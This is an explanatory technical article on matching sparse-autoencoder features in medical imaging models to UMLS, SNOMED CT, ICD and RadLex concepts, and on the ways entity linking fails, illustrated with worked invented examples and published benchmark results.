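# Matching Features Discovered in Medical AI Models to UMLS and Other Clinical Vocabularies

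## Discovered features, clinical vocabularies and what a match between them claims

Medical AI models turn a scan, a clinical note or a hospital record into a long vector of numbers and compute their predictions from it. Researchers can rewrite that vector as a handful of active features, out of thousands that a second, smaller network has learned without medical labels. Each feature is inactive on most inputs. Its meaning is unknown at first, and many researchers look for a matching term in a curated medical vocabulary such as the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). Grounding a feature means assigning it to a vocabulary term, with evidence that the two mean the same thing.

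In an invented example, a team runs 10,000 abdominal CT scans through a model and finds that feature number 1,207 is active on 300 of them. The team names the feature "ascites", the medical term for free fluid in the abdominal cavity. By choosing that name, the team claims that the feature is active when the patient has ascites and inactive otherwise. Anyone with enough scans can check this claim, but they need to know something about how the feature arose and what "ascites" means in the vocabularies, which is not as settled as it may seem.

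### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

The individual numbers in a raw vector are hard to interpret. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model represents a concept such as "heart failure" with many internal numbers, each of which also helps represent many other concepts. Researchers call this superposition. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. The vectors that imaging models compute for whole CT scans are also polysemantic.

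A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to replace polysemantic numbers with monosemantic features. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, trained SAEs on the vectors of Merlin, a model that handles both 3D CT scans and text, and their equations are the classic ones. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be Merlin's vector for one scan, a list of $m$ numbers. An encoder turns it into $k$ feature activations, with $k$ larger than $m$:

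$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_e \mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_e)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_e$ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, $\mathbf{b}_e$ holds one learned offset per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{f}} = \mathbf{W}_d \mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Each feature has its own column in $\mathbf{W}_d$, its decoder vector. The rebuilt vector is the sum of the active features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its activation, plus the fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_d$. Silent features add nothing. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to lower a loss:

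$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{f} - \hat{\mathbf{f}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The sparsity term is the sum of all activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks.

A toy SAE with two input numbers and three features shows the trade-off. Its decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder rows are the same three vectors. The encoder offsets are −5, −5 and −0.2, the decoder offset is zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The input is $\mathbf{f} = (3, 4)$.

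- Before ReLU the three features come to 3 − 5 = −2, 4 − 5 = −1 and (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) − 0.2 = 4.8.
- After ReLU, $\mathbf{z} = (0, 0, 4.8)$. Only feature 3 is active.
- The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), close to the input but slightly short of it.
- The loss is 0.04 for the reconstruction error plus 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48 for sparsity, or 0.52.

A code of (3, 4, 0) would rebuild the input perfectly with features 1 and 2, but its activations sum to 7, giving a loss of 0.70. One well-placed feature gives a lower loss than an exact mixture of two. Over thousands of scans, this difference pushes decoder vectors towards directions that recur in the data, and researchers hope many of them correspond to things a radiologist would recognise.

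Not every SAE uses this penalty. Metzger and colleagues also describe TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold. Researchers usually train and compare several SAEs with different numbers of features and degrees of sparsity. The available features therefore depend partly on those choices, and also on which single layer of the model each SAE covers.

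The equations contain no medical terms. Haque and colleagues trained on image vectors alone and used the radiology reports only for checking afterwards. Training produces numbered features. Feature 1,207, for example, consists of an encoder row, an offset and a decoder vector, and running the scans through the model then gives a list of those that activate it. A low loss doesn't guarantee that a feature has a single meaning. Sparsity makes monosemantic features more likely, but some features remain obscure or mixed.

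### What "ascites" refers to in the UMLS

The US National Library of Medicine builds the UMLS from vocabularies that other organizations wrote for other purposes, including patient records, billing, public health statistics and the indexing of medical articles. Its core is a database called the Metathesaurus. The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) reports that the May 2026 release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million distinct names from 195 source vocabularies, or roughly five names per concept.

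The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS® Reference Manual* (2009) describes how the UMLS groups names into concepts in layers. The lowest layer is the atom, a single name as it occurs in a single source. "Ascites" in SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, is one atom, and "Ascites" in MeSH, the library's own indexing vocabulary, is another. Atoms with exactly the same spelling share a string identifier. A program then groups strings that differ only in small ways, such as singular and plural forms, under a term identifier. Finally, human editors judge which names mean the same thing and put them under one concept unique identifier, or CUI.

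The CUI for ascites is C0003962, and its digits carry no information about the concept. The record at NCBI, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, lists "Hydroperitoneum", "Hydrops abdominis", "Peritoneal effusion" and "Accumulation of fluid in the abdomen" as synonyms. Comparing spellings would not have identified these terms as synonyms.

Every concept also has at least one semantic type, a broad category from a set of about 130. Ascites (C0003962) is a "Disease or Syndrome". The Semantic Network, a separate part of the UMLS, lists relations that can hold between types. In one of the National Library of Medicine's examples, an "Injury or Poisoning" disrupts a "Physiologic Function". Hierarchies connect individual concepts. One hierarchy on the NCBI record places ascites below "Abnormal abdomen morphology" and above narrower concepts such as chylous ascites (milky fluid from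 leaking lymph vessels), hemorrhagic ascites and loculated ascites (fluid trapped in pockets). A name that looks like a variant can be a separate concept. For example, NCBI lists *Fetal ascites* under its own CUI, C1285291.

Judging synonymy is, according to the manual, "not an exact science." When editors discover that two CUIs name the same concept, they retire one. A single string can have several CUIs, as "Cold" does, and where two sources disagree about how concepts relate, the Metathesaurus includes both versions. The most important limit for grounding is that the library adds names and links but almost no concepts, so an idea missing from every source vocabulary is generally missing from the UMLS too.

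### SNOMED CT, ICD and RadLex

Three vocabularies come up again and again in work on medical models, and they treat ascites differently because their makers had different purposes.

SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes SNOMED CT as a common language for indexing, storing, retrieving and aggregating clinical data. Many of its concepts are defined using other concepts. Find-A-Code's *Ascites 389026000* defines ascites by a kind of abnormality, "Serous effusion", and a place, "Peritoneal cavity structure". The hierarchy lists ascites under both disorders of the abdomen and disorders of body cavities.

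The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes and countries adapt, is designed for counting and billing. Its codes sort cases into categories, so it needs rules about which code takes precedence. The US version, ICD-10-CM, has the code R18 for ascites (fluid in the abdomen), but BioPortal's *Ascites* entry excludes ascites in alcoholic cirrhosis (coded K70.31) and in alcoholic hepatitis (K70.11). A patient can therefore have ascites without having R18 in the record. BioPortal also links R18 to two CUIs, C0003962 and C3665480, and to two semantic types, so it is ambiguous which UMLS concept the code matches.

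RadLex is the Radiological Society of North America's vocabulary of radiology terms, and it uses the language of imaging reports. The RadLex record for *ascites* in CISMeF, Rouen University Hospital's catalogue, gives the UMLS identifier C0003962.

A shared CUI links names but doesn't change each source's rules for using them. MeSH also has such a rule: CISMeF's *ascites* record for MeSH includes an instruction to indexers not to use the heading for routine liver cirrhosis. Definitions vary too, and CISMeF's *Peritoneal Effusion* entry collects several. One, from a scale for grading side effects of treatment, covers serous or hemorrhagic fluid, while SNOMED CT's definition mentions only a serous effusion. Another, from US cardiology bodies, covers fluid "as determined by physical examination". A CT scan can show a thin rim of fluid that no physical examination would find. Whether feature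 1,207 should be active on such a scan depends on which definition of ascites the team had in mind.

### Three routes from a feature to a term

One way to match features to clinical terms needs no labelled scans. It uses models with a joint embedding space, in which matching images and texts lie close together. A feature's decoder vector is a direction in the model's internal space. If the text half of the model places the word "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen) in that same space, a researcher can measure the angle between the two vectors, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researcher repeats this for every term on a list and picks the nearest, as Haque and colleagues do for CT. The method takes little compute and covers thousands of terms. But some term is always nearest, even when none is right. A small angle is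 evidence about the geometry of the model, and the method doesn't check whether the patients had ascites.

Labelled data allow a more direct comparison. If each scan comes with a list of findings, from a radiologist, a report or a set of billing codes, the researcher can compare the scans on which the feature is active with the scans that carry each label, and choose the label that fits best. This tests the claim itself, to the extent that the labels are good. Labels from ICD codes would have the R18 problem, so a feature that detected ascites perfectly would appear to be wrong for every patient with ascites from alcoholic cirrhosis. Labels from reports can be incomplete because radiologists often leave out normal or secondary findings. The method also cannot choose a term for which nobody made labels, however well that term fits.

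In the remaining method, a physician or a language model looks at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. A detection test can then check whether a judge can use the description to pick out the inputs that activate the feature from a mixed set. Instead of this test, or in addition to it, a researcher can link the description to a vocabulary code, which introduces its own errors. Unlike the other two methods, a free description can capture a pattern that has no entry in any list. But describers differ. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage). One physician might call it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which are separate diagnoses with separate codes. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping every rater's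 label and reporting how far the raters agree, rather than choosing a label by simple majority vote.

A detection test supports the description that was tested, not a code linked to it afterwards. Suppose a judge does well with the description "fluid around the liver", and a program then links that phrase to C0003962. The code is broader than the phrase because it also covers fluid in the pelvis, so it would need its own test.

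### Precision and recall of a match

Whatever the method, anyone who matches a feature to a concept is claiming that the feature is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. Suppose a radiologist reviews all 10,000 scans in the invented example and finds ascites on 400 of them.

| | Ascites present | Ascites absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1,207 active | 240 | 60 | 300 |
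| Feature 1,207 silent | 160 | 9,540 | 9,700 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the active scans that show the concept:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active and present}}{\text{active}} = \frac{240}{300} = 80\%$$

Recall is the share of the scans with the concept on which the feature is active:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active and present}}{\text{present}} = \frac{240}{400} = 60\%$$

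Accuracy would be misleading here. The feature matches the radiologist's label on 9,780 of the 10,000 scans, or 97.8%, but a feature that was never active would match on 96% because ascites is uncommon.

Both figures depend on the threshold the researcher sets for counting a feature as active, since activation is a matter of degree. If a stricter threshold left 100 active scans, 95 of them with ascites, precision would rise to 95% and recall would fall to about 24%. A gallery of a feature's ten strongest scans, a common way of presenting such results, is therefore weak evidence. All ten may show ascites even if the feature is inactive for most patients who have it, and the gallery omits the weaker activations, where the other meanings of a mixed feature tend to appear.

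### Coverage gaps, false matches and fragmentation

A match can fail because of a coverage gap, where the feature has a clinical meaning but the vocabulary, or the list that researchers drew from it, has no term for it. For example, a feature might be active only when fluid has collected behind the liver in patients recovering from liver surgery. A surgeon would recognise this pattern, but the closest term on the list might be "ascites". Adding more UMLS terms to the list solves the problem only if one of the source vocabularies has a better term. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their list, which they drew from the UMLS and extended with a language model, cannot cover every abdominal disease, anatomical variant or incidental finding.

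A false match pairs a feature with a term that does not describe what activates it. If a second look at the 300 scans in the table showed a shrunken, nodular liver on every one, the feature would be detecting cirrhosis, and its 80% precision for ascites would arise only because cirrhosis often causes ascites. The 60 active scans without fluid would come from patients with cirrhosis but no ascites. The 160 scans with ascites that did not activate the feature would come from patients whose ascites has another cause, such as cancer or heart failure. Because a summary score cannot separate a concept from another that often occurs with it, a careful check includes scans that have one without the other.

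Fragmentation occurs when one clinical concept is spread over many features. Suppose the SAE has learned four features for ascites: fluid around the liver, fluid in the pelvis, fluid between loops of bowel, and very large volumes that fill the whole abdomen. Each is active on 100 of the 400 scans with ascites and on hardly any others, so each has high precision but only 25% recall. A researcher who requires a single good match for "ascites" would conclude that the model has not learned it. If at least one of the four features is active on 360 of the 400 scans, their joint recall is 90%. Low recall alone does not prove fragmentation, though. A feature for loculated ascites will also have low recall against "ascites", and the remedy in that case is to match it to the narrower term, one step down the hierarchy.

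These errors matter because people will act on the names. Haque and colleagues intend their summaries for clinicians, who could use them to verify findings or diagnose the model's mistakes. A clinician who reads "ascites" in the summary for a patient who has cirrhosis but no fluid in the abdomen may search for fluid anyway, or may decide that the model detected something the radiologist missed. Metzger and colleagues would limit SAEs to auditing a model after the fact, because features do not establish that a recommendation is correct or safe, but audits also depend on the names. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses ascites to predict liver failure might switch off the one feature with that name, see no change in the predictions, and report that the model does not use ascites. That report would be wrong if three other features for the same fluid still contributed to the prediction.

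## Linking a phrase to a UMLS code, and how that step fails

Researchers who compare a feature with labelled scans often take the labels from radiology reports or figure captions. Others already have a written description of a feature and may want a code for it. Both need entity linking, which means finding the vocabulary code for a phrase in a text. A linker first finds the phrases that name something clinical, then chooses a code for each. Mistakes at either step produce wrong labels, and researchers then misname the features that match them.

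### ConceptCLIP's 23 million captions

One of the largest uses of entity linking in medical imaging is the training set for ConceptCLIP, a model that embeds medical images and text in the same space. Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, collected 23 million captioned figures from 6.2 million open-access articles and linked the captions to UMLS concepts. Each "triplet" in the set is an image, its caption and the caption's concepts. The model learns to place regions of an image close to those concepts, so it learns an incorrect association when a caption is linked to the wrong CUI.

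The linking pipeline has three stages:

1. SciSpacy, an open-source library for biomedical text, finds the phrases. Nie and colleagues cite a score of 0.84 F1 on BC5CDR, a test set of article abstracts.
2. SciSpacy's linker compares each phrase with UMLS concepts and keeps only matches with a similarity above 0.8. Nie and colleagues report 95% precision for this stage "on internal validation".
3. PubMedBERT, a language model trained on medical articles, checks whether the concept fits the caption.

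F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The 0.84 almost certainly measures only how well a model finds phrases, not how well it links them to UMLS codes. *ScispaCy* (Neumann, King and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the library, reports an F1 of 83.92% on BC5CDR for a model trained on that dataset to mark chemicals and diseases. Marking "pulmonary embolism" as a disease counts as correct, even though the model doesn't produce a CUI. The score doesn't cover body parts or procedures.

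SciSpacy also has a general phrase finder that covers many more kinds of terms, but it reached only 68.97% F1 on MedMentions, a set of abstracts that annotators linked to the UMLS. If Nie and colleagues used the model trained on BC5CDR, their pipeline would have found little besides chemicals and diseases. The 0.84 doesn't apply to their pipeline if they used the general model, because it was measured on a different one.

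*Automated SNOMED CT Concept Annotation in Clinical Text Using Bi-GRU Neural Networks* (Noori, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.90 on discharge notes, which is easy to mistake for a linking score. The model tags each word as the start of a concept, the continuation of one, or neither. It doesn't choose which of SNOMED CT's hundreds of thousands of concepts a phrase refers to.

The meaning of the 0.8 threshold depends on how the linker computes similarity. Nie and colleagues describe a score from a clinical BERT model, one of a family of language models that turn text into vectors. The linker that Neumann and colleagues published compares spellings instead. It cuts each name into overlapping three-character pieces, gives rarer pieces more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between two names from the pieces they share. The source code of PyOBO, a package that builds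 on SciSpacy's linker, still describes an index of this kind. Nie and colleagues may have replaced the linker's scoring with their own or misdescribed it.

A score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning in either version. A high spelling score shows only that two names look alike, and a score of 0.8 between BERT vectors may be barely above what unrelated phrases get. *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV* (Noori, Mohanty and Manda, 2025) computed BERT scores for pairs of concepts that occur in the same hospital note, and most were near 0.75. The pairs include fever and pneumonia, which often occur together but are different concepts. The paper interprets the high scores as a sign that the concepts are related. The scores may instead be high because a few directions shared by all inputs dominate a language model's internal vectors, as *Sparse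 Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out. Two unrelated phrases can then score high too.

The 95% figure is the share of links above the threshold that were correct on a validation set whose size, source and annotators Nie and colleagues do not describe. They also call the threshold "empirically optimized". If they chose it on the same captions that they used to measure precision, the figure is somewhat optimistic. Even if 95% precision holds across all 23 million captions, one link per caption would produce 1.15 million wrong links. Precision also doesn't count the concepts that the pipeline missed, and a stricter threshold makes it miss more. Nie and colleagues report no separate figure for the third stage.

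An independent check of SciSpacy gave a much lower figure. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) ran two linkers on 40 answer options from a medical exam and judged every link by hand. Of SciSpacy's 122 links, 57 (46.7%) were correct, 23 were true but too general to be useful, and 42 were wrong. MetaMap, an older tool from the National Library of Medicine, returned 180 links, of which 64 (35.6%) were correct, but it found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, compared with 36 for SciSpacy. Exam options are short and give a linker little context, and Zeng and colleagues did not use ConceptCLIP's threshold or context check. Their result therefore doesn't refute the 95%, but it suggests that much of that figure depends on the filtering.

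### Dictionaries, embeddings and language models

A dictionary linker looks a phrase up in a list of names. It is fast, can only return codes that exist, and lets a person trace each answer to an entry. It fails when a clinician writes something that isn't on the list, or when the same name belongs to several concepts. SciSpacy compares spellings, which is a loose form of dictionary lookup that tolerates typing errors and small variations.

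An embedding linker turns the phrase and every name in the vocabulary into vectors and returns the nearest name. The best-known model for this is SapBERT, which was trained on sets of UMLS synonyms so that "kidney stone" and "renal calculus" end up close together although they share no words. General language models are worse at this without such training. Yang and colleagues matched disease terms between two vocabularies and scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right term always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. String comparison scored 0.779, while the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B, a general language model, scored 0.701. Replacing the vectors with SAE features and giving more weight to rare features raised the score to 0.817. Without the rarity weights, the SAE features scored 0.696 because features active on almost every term outweighed the informative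 ones.

Generative language models can also write the code directly. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. Each model received discharge summaries with the phrases already marked and had to return SNOMED CT codes. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they returned did not exist in the current US edition. Abbreviations for blood tests caused the most trouble. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, GPT-5.2 sometimes returned a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. One of those codes was correct for the test, but another was for the largest dimension of a tumour.

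A program can catch most of the invented codes, because the last digit of a SNOMED CT code can be computed from the others and the models usually got it wrong. Codes that were once valid, about 4% of the distinct codes, are harder to notice, as are codes from the private extensions that organisations such as Kaiser Permanente add to SNOMED CT. When Born and colleagues had the models choose from five retrieved candidates, invented codes almost disappeared, but the models still often chose the wrong concept or had no right one to choose from.

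The strongest current systems combine the methods. A fast search collects a short list of candidates, and a slower model then uses the phrase's context to pick one.

### One sentence worked by hand

An invented CT report reads, "Stable left staghorn calculus and hypoattenuating liver lesion; no PE." This means a branching stone in the left kidney hasn't changed since the last scan, part of the liver looks darker than its surroundings, and there is no clot in the lung arteries.

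The first word, "stable", is ambiguous. In *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (2025), Davidson, Hardman and colleagues looked at "stable" and four similar phrases in annotated hospital notes. Clinicians had linked them 238 times, to five different concepts. "Patient's condition stable" accounted for 206 of those links and "Symptom not changed" for 20, and the three best systems in the competition got none of those 20 right. A linker that returns the most common concept would record that the patient's condition is stable, when the radiologist wrote only that a stone was stable.

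"Staghorn calculus" has its own SNOMED CT concept, below the broader "Renal calculus". *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate a common near miss, in which a linker returns the parent concept instead of the child. The parent is also true of the patient, so a reader may not notice the error. But a feature that is active only on staghorn stones would then have low recall against the label "renal calculus", as a feature for loculated ascites does against "ascites".

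For "hypoattenuating liver lesion", suppose the vocabulary has no entry but does have "hyperattenuating liver lesion", for an area that is brighter than its surroundings. The first name has 26 three-character pieces, counting spaces, and the second has 27. They share 23. Without the rarity weights, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{23}{\sqrt{26 \times 27}} \approx 0.87$$

which is above 0.8. The linker would return nearly the opposite of what the radiologist saw. The weights would change the exact number. If the vocabulary did list the right name, that name would score 1 and win, so the missing entry is what produces the false match.

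"PE" can stand for pulmonary embolism, pleural effusion or physical examination. Neumann and colleagues found that abbreviations made up a substantial proportion of the cases in which the right concept was missing from SciSpacy's candidates. They added a program that replaces an abbreviation with its long form, but only if the long form appears in the same text. This can work for an article that contains "pulmonary embolism (PE)", but it seldom helps with radiology reports, because radiologists writing for other physicians rarely spell the term out.

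A linker can also miss negation. If it reads "no PE", expands "PE" correctly and ignores "no", it labels the scan "pulmonary embolism" even though the patient doesn't have one. None of ConceptCLIP's three stages, as Nie and colleagues describe them, detects negation. The context check is unlikely to catch the error, because a caption that reports no embolism is still about embolism. Figure captions mostly describe what is visible, so this probably produces fewer wrong labels in ConceptCLIP's data than it would in radiology reports, which routinely list many absent findings. MetaMap has a negation detector, and researchers can add one to other linkers.

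Negation errors can create a false match as well as weaken a true one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 scans are for suspected embolism, and 150 of those 1,000 patients have one. All 1,000 reports mention embolism, and the other 9,000 do not. A linker that ignores negation assigns the embolism label to all 1,000 reports, including the 850 for patients without one.

| | Active scans | Precision against the labels | Recall against the labels |
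|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for clots in the lung arteries | 150 | 100% | 15% |
| Feature for the contrast timing used in embolism scans | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The researcher would give the name "pulmonary embolism" to the feature for contrast timing, and would have excellent scores to support it.

### Accuracy on the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge

The largest public test for clinical linking began as a competition that SNOMED International sponsored from December 2023 to March 2024. Davidson and colleagues report that six annotators with clinical backgrounds created the data by linking 74,808 phrases in 272 hospital discharge notes to 6,624 concepts. Systems have to find the phrases themselves and choose a code for each.

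The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which counts characters. For a concept $c$, let $G_c$ be the characters that the annotators linked to it and $P_c$ the characters that the system linked to it. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|G_c \cap P_c|}{|G_c \cup P_c|}$$

and the final score is the average over all concepts. "Staghorn calculus" has 17 characters. A system that links only "calculus" to the right concept scores 8/17, or 0.47, if the concept occurs nowhere else. A system that links the whole phrase to "Renal calculus" scores 0 for staghorn calculus. It also adds a second 0 to the average if no annotator used "Renal calculus" in the test notes. The measure treats this near miss as harshly as an unrelated diagnosis, and a concept that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs hundreds of times.

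KIRI, a dictionary system, won with a score of 0.420. SNOBERT, which uses BERT models, scored 0.419, a difference that was not statistically significant. MITEL-UNIUD, which uses generative models with retrieval, came third with 0.378. The median entry scored 0.257. Davidson and colleagues concluded that no entry was usable for clinical decision support, and that a shortage of examples mattered more than the choice of method.

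SNOMED International now runs the test as an open benchmark on about 20 hidden notes. Songsiritat's system, SNO-PI, led the benchmark on October 18, 2026, with a score of 0.539. Its score rises to 0.66 when common concepts count for more. SNO-PI uses SapBERT to collect ten candidates for each phrase, and a group of language models then ranks them.

Born and colleagues also used the challenge notes, but added many new annotations, which they produced with a commercial linking engine. Their employer, Emtelligent, sells a linker, and they acknowledge that annotating this way favours it, so this section omits that linker's score.

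| System | Method | Test data | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Dictionary | 2024 competition | 0.420 |
| SNOBERT | BERT models | 2024 competition | 0.419 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | Generative models with retrieval | 2024 competition | 0.378 |
| Organisers' reference system | Dictionary, after KIRI | 2026 benchmark | 0.458 |
| SNO-PI | SapBERT and reranking | 2026 benchmark | 0.539 |
| KIRI, retrained | Dictionary | Notes re-annotated by Born and colleagues | 0.505 |
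| Claude Opus 4.6 with retrieval | Generative model | Notes re-annotated by Born and colleagues | 0.146 |

Scores are comparable only within the same test data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored low partly because it relied on a simple retriever, which offered five candidates and compared phrases only with each concept's full formal name, so its score isn't an upper limit for language models. No system can realistically reach a perfect score, because agreement between the annotators averaged 0.85 even when differences in exact phrase boundaries were ignored.

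Rare concepts cause most of the difficulty. The annotated notes cover only about 3% of the roughly 219,000 concepts that a system may use, and Noori (2026) found in *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* that 31% of the concepts in the original test notes never occur in the training notes. On these unseen concepts, KIRI's score fell from 0.526 to 0.270. Davidson and colleagues identified 1,260 concepts on which all three winners scored below 0.1, while every winner scored above 0.95 on a quarter of the concepts. An average of 0.42 therefore describes few individual concepts, and someone who needs labels for one finding should measure the linker on that finding.

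SNO-PI's intermediate results show that searching for the nearest term is a good way to shortlist concepts for a feature's name but a poor way to choose among them. SapBERT's ten candidates included the right concept for 97% of phrases, but the first candidate was right for only 28.5% of phrases whose concept occurred in the training notes and 55% of the others. The lower figure for familiar concepts probably reflects clinical shorthand. Under the challenge's rules, for instance, "hgb" means the measurement of hemoglobin, not the substance. After training on SNOMED CT's own names and hierarchy and then on annotated notes, one of the reranking models put the right concept first for 95% of the familiar concepts and 83% of the unseen ones.

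A high score on this benchmark would not make a linker safe for labelling scans. The notes are discharge summaries, and their shorthand differs from a radiologist's. The rules also require a system to link a negated finding to the plain concept. Linking "no PE" to pulmonary embolism counts as correct, and so does linking a relative's cancer to cancer. Davidson and colleagues left out markers for negation to keep the task simple, and they recommend adding them.

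### Synonyms left apart and meanings run together

Linking can fail even when the linker chooses a reasonable code, because the UMLS keeps some synonyms under separate CUIs. If "cardiac ultrasound" and "echocardiography", two names for one examination, had separate CUIs, a researcher who counts scans by CUI would split that examination's scans into two groups. A feature that is active on all of them would then seem to have poor precision for each CUI.

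Some of these splits arise when a new source vocabulary enters the UMLS. *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED*, a study of a drug side-effect vocabulary, describes a blood test for aluminium that received one CUI under its British spelling (C1578975) and another under its American spelling (C1318288). Other splits are matters of judgment. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* points to Raynaud disease and Raynaud phenomenon, which have separate CUIs. They are practically the same for a search of the research literature, but a specialist may want to keep them apart because one term often implies an underlying disease and the other implies none. The UMLS inherits different policies on such questions from its sources instead of applying a single policy.

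The MedDRA study also found many pairs of distinct concepts that the UMLS treats as synonyms. Codes in the source vocabularies can also be broader than CUIs. *A Dataset for Evaluating Contextualized Representation of Biomedical Concepts in Language Models* gives the example of MeSH code D020274, which maps to three CUIs, for autoimmune encephalitis, autoimmune diseases of the nervous system and immune disorders of the nervous system. Converting such a MeSH label to a single CUI requires choosing among them, which the original indexer did not do.

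The concepts a linker finds also depend on the UMLS release. Zeng and colleagues kept SciSpacy's phrase finder fixed and changed only the list of concepts behind it. Moving from the first release of 2020 to the first release of 2021 raised the average number of linked concepts per exam question from 57.7 to 71.8. Each later release changed the result for at least 99.4% of the questions. They also reviewed 25 studies that used the UMLS to answer medical questions, and 84% did not report which release they used. Two groups using different releases could run the same linker on the same reports and get different labels for a feature.

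Linking also fails when the UMLS has no concept for a phrase. Neumann and colleagues report that SciSpacy's subset of the UMLS covers 99% of the concepts in MedMentions, but MedMentions contains only phrases for which annotators had found a UMLS concept. ShARe/CLEF 2014, a set of hospital documents that includes radiology reports, is a better test because annotators marked every disorder before looking for its UMLS code (CUI). *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* reports that about 30% of these annotations have no CUI, which suggests that the vocabulary can express roughly 70% of the disorders in such text. The share for radiology today may well be different, because the dataset also includes discharge summaries and heart tests and relies on a UMLS release from 2011. The heart failure study removed the phrases without a CUI before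 testing its linker, so its accuracy figures apply only to phrases that have one.

### Findings that need several codes

A vocabulary may have a code for each part of a phrase but no single code for the whole phrase. One example is "small left pleural effusion and large right pneumothorax" (fluid around the left lung and air around the right one). The vocabulary may have a code for left pleural effusion but none that also includes its size. In SNOMED CT, users can combine several concepts through post-coordination, which means building an expression that ties "left" and "small" to the effusion.

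Most linkers instead return a plain list of codes, which for this phrase would be effusion, pneumothorax, left, right, small and large. "Large right pleural effusion and small left pneumothorax" gives the same list, though a physician would treat the two patients very differently. If the linker drops side and size, the labels are true but coarse, so a feature that detects only left-sided effusions would have low recall against them.

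Benchmarks mostly avoid phrases that need more than one code. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators to choose the closest single concept rather than combine several. *Team Fusion@ SU@ BC8 SympTEMIST track* (2026), which describes a linker for symptoms in Spanish clinical text, removed all such phrases from the training and test data. Published accuracy figures are therefore little evidence of how linkers handle a large part of what radiologists write.

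A related difficulty arises when two diagnoses share a word. In "Family History of cancer—lung and liver", the word "cancer" applies to both lung and liver, but the challenge's rules allowed only one code for each stretch of text, so annotators had to link liver cancer to the word "liver" alone. Davidson and colleagues report that this made the annotations inconsistent, and they would now let both diagnoses share the whole phrase. A linker that learns from the current annotations may mistake a mention of an organ for a mention of cancer in that organ.

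### When the right answer is "no code"

A method that returns the nearest term will return one for every phrase, including the roughly 30% in ShARe/CLEF that have no matching term. The SympTEMIST team's linker first looks for an exact match among the known names and otherwise takes the closest name by SapBERT similarity. Its training data contained 59 mentions that annotators had marked "NO CODE", which a closest-name search cannot return. If a feature label has no matching term, such a method gives it a false match that looks like any other, so the results don't show the gap in coverage.

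The simplest remedy is a threshold like ConceptCLIP's, below which the linker returns nothing. But a threshold high enough to reject wrong matches can also reject correct ones. The phrase for the dark liver lesion scored 0.87 against its near-opposite, while a correct match with an unusual spelling might score 0.6.

SNO-PI makes "no code" one of the options. Its reranking models compare the ten candidates and an eleventh option, NONE, and the eleven probabilities add up to 1. If the annotators linked the phrase to concept $y$, the training loss is

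$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y - \lambda \log(p_y + p_{\text{NONE}})$$

and if they linked it to nothing, the loss is $-\log p_{\text{NONE}}$. Here $p_y$ is the probability of the right concept, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The second term grows only when probability goes to wrong concepts. With $\lambda = 1$, suppose a model gives the right concept a probability of 0.5. If it puts 0.4 on NONE and 0.1 on wrong concepts, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. If it puts 0.1 on NONE and 0.4 on wrong concepts, the loss is 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20. Training thus makes a missing label cheaper than a wrong one.

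The system rejected about 91% of the proposed phrases that annotators had not linked, in notes that Songsiritat had kept out of training. This caution also leaves some phrases unlinked when the right concept has been found. One of the reranking models put the right concept first for 83% of phrases with unseen concepts, but its confidence was high enough to link only 73% of them. Missing those links would be a real loss in a search tool, but caution is usually worthwhile when naming features, because a researcher can send an unlabelled phrase to a physician and has no reason to do so with a wrong label that looks reliable.

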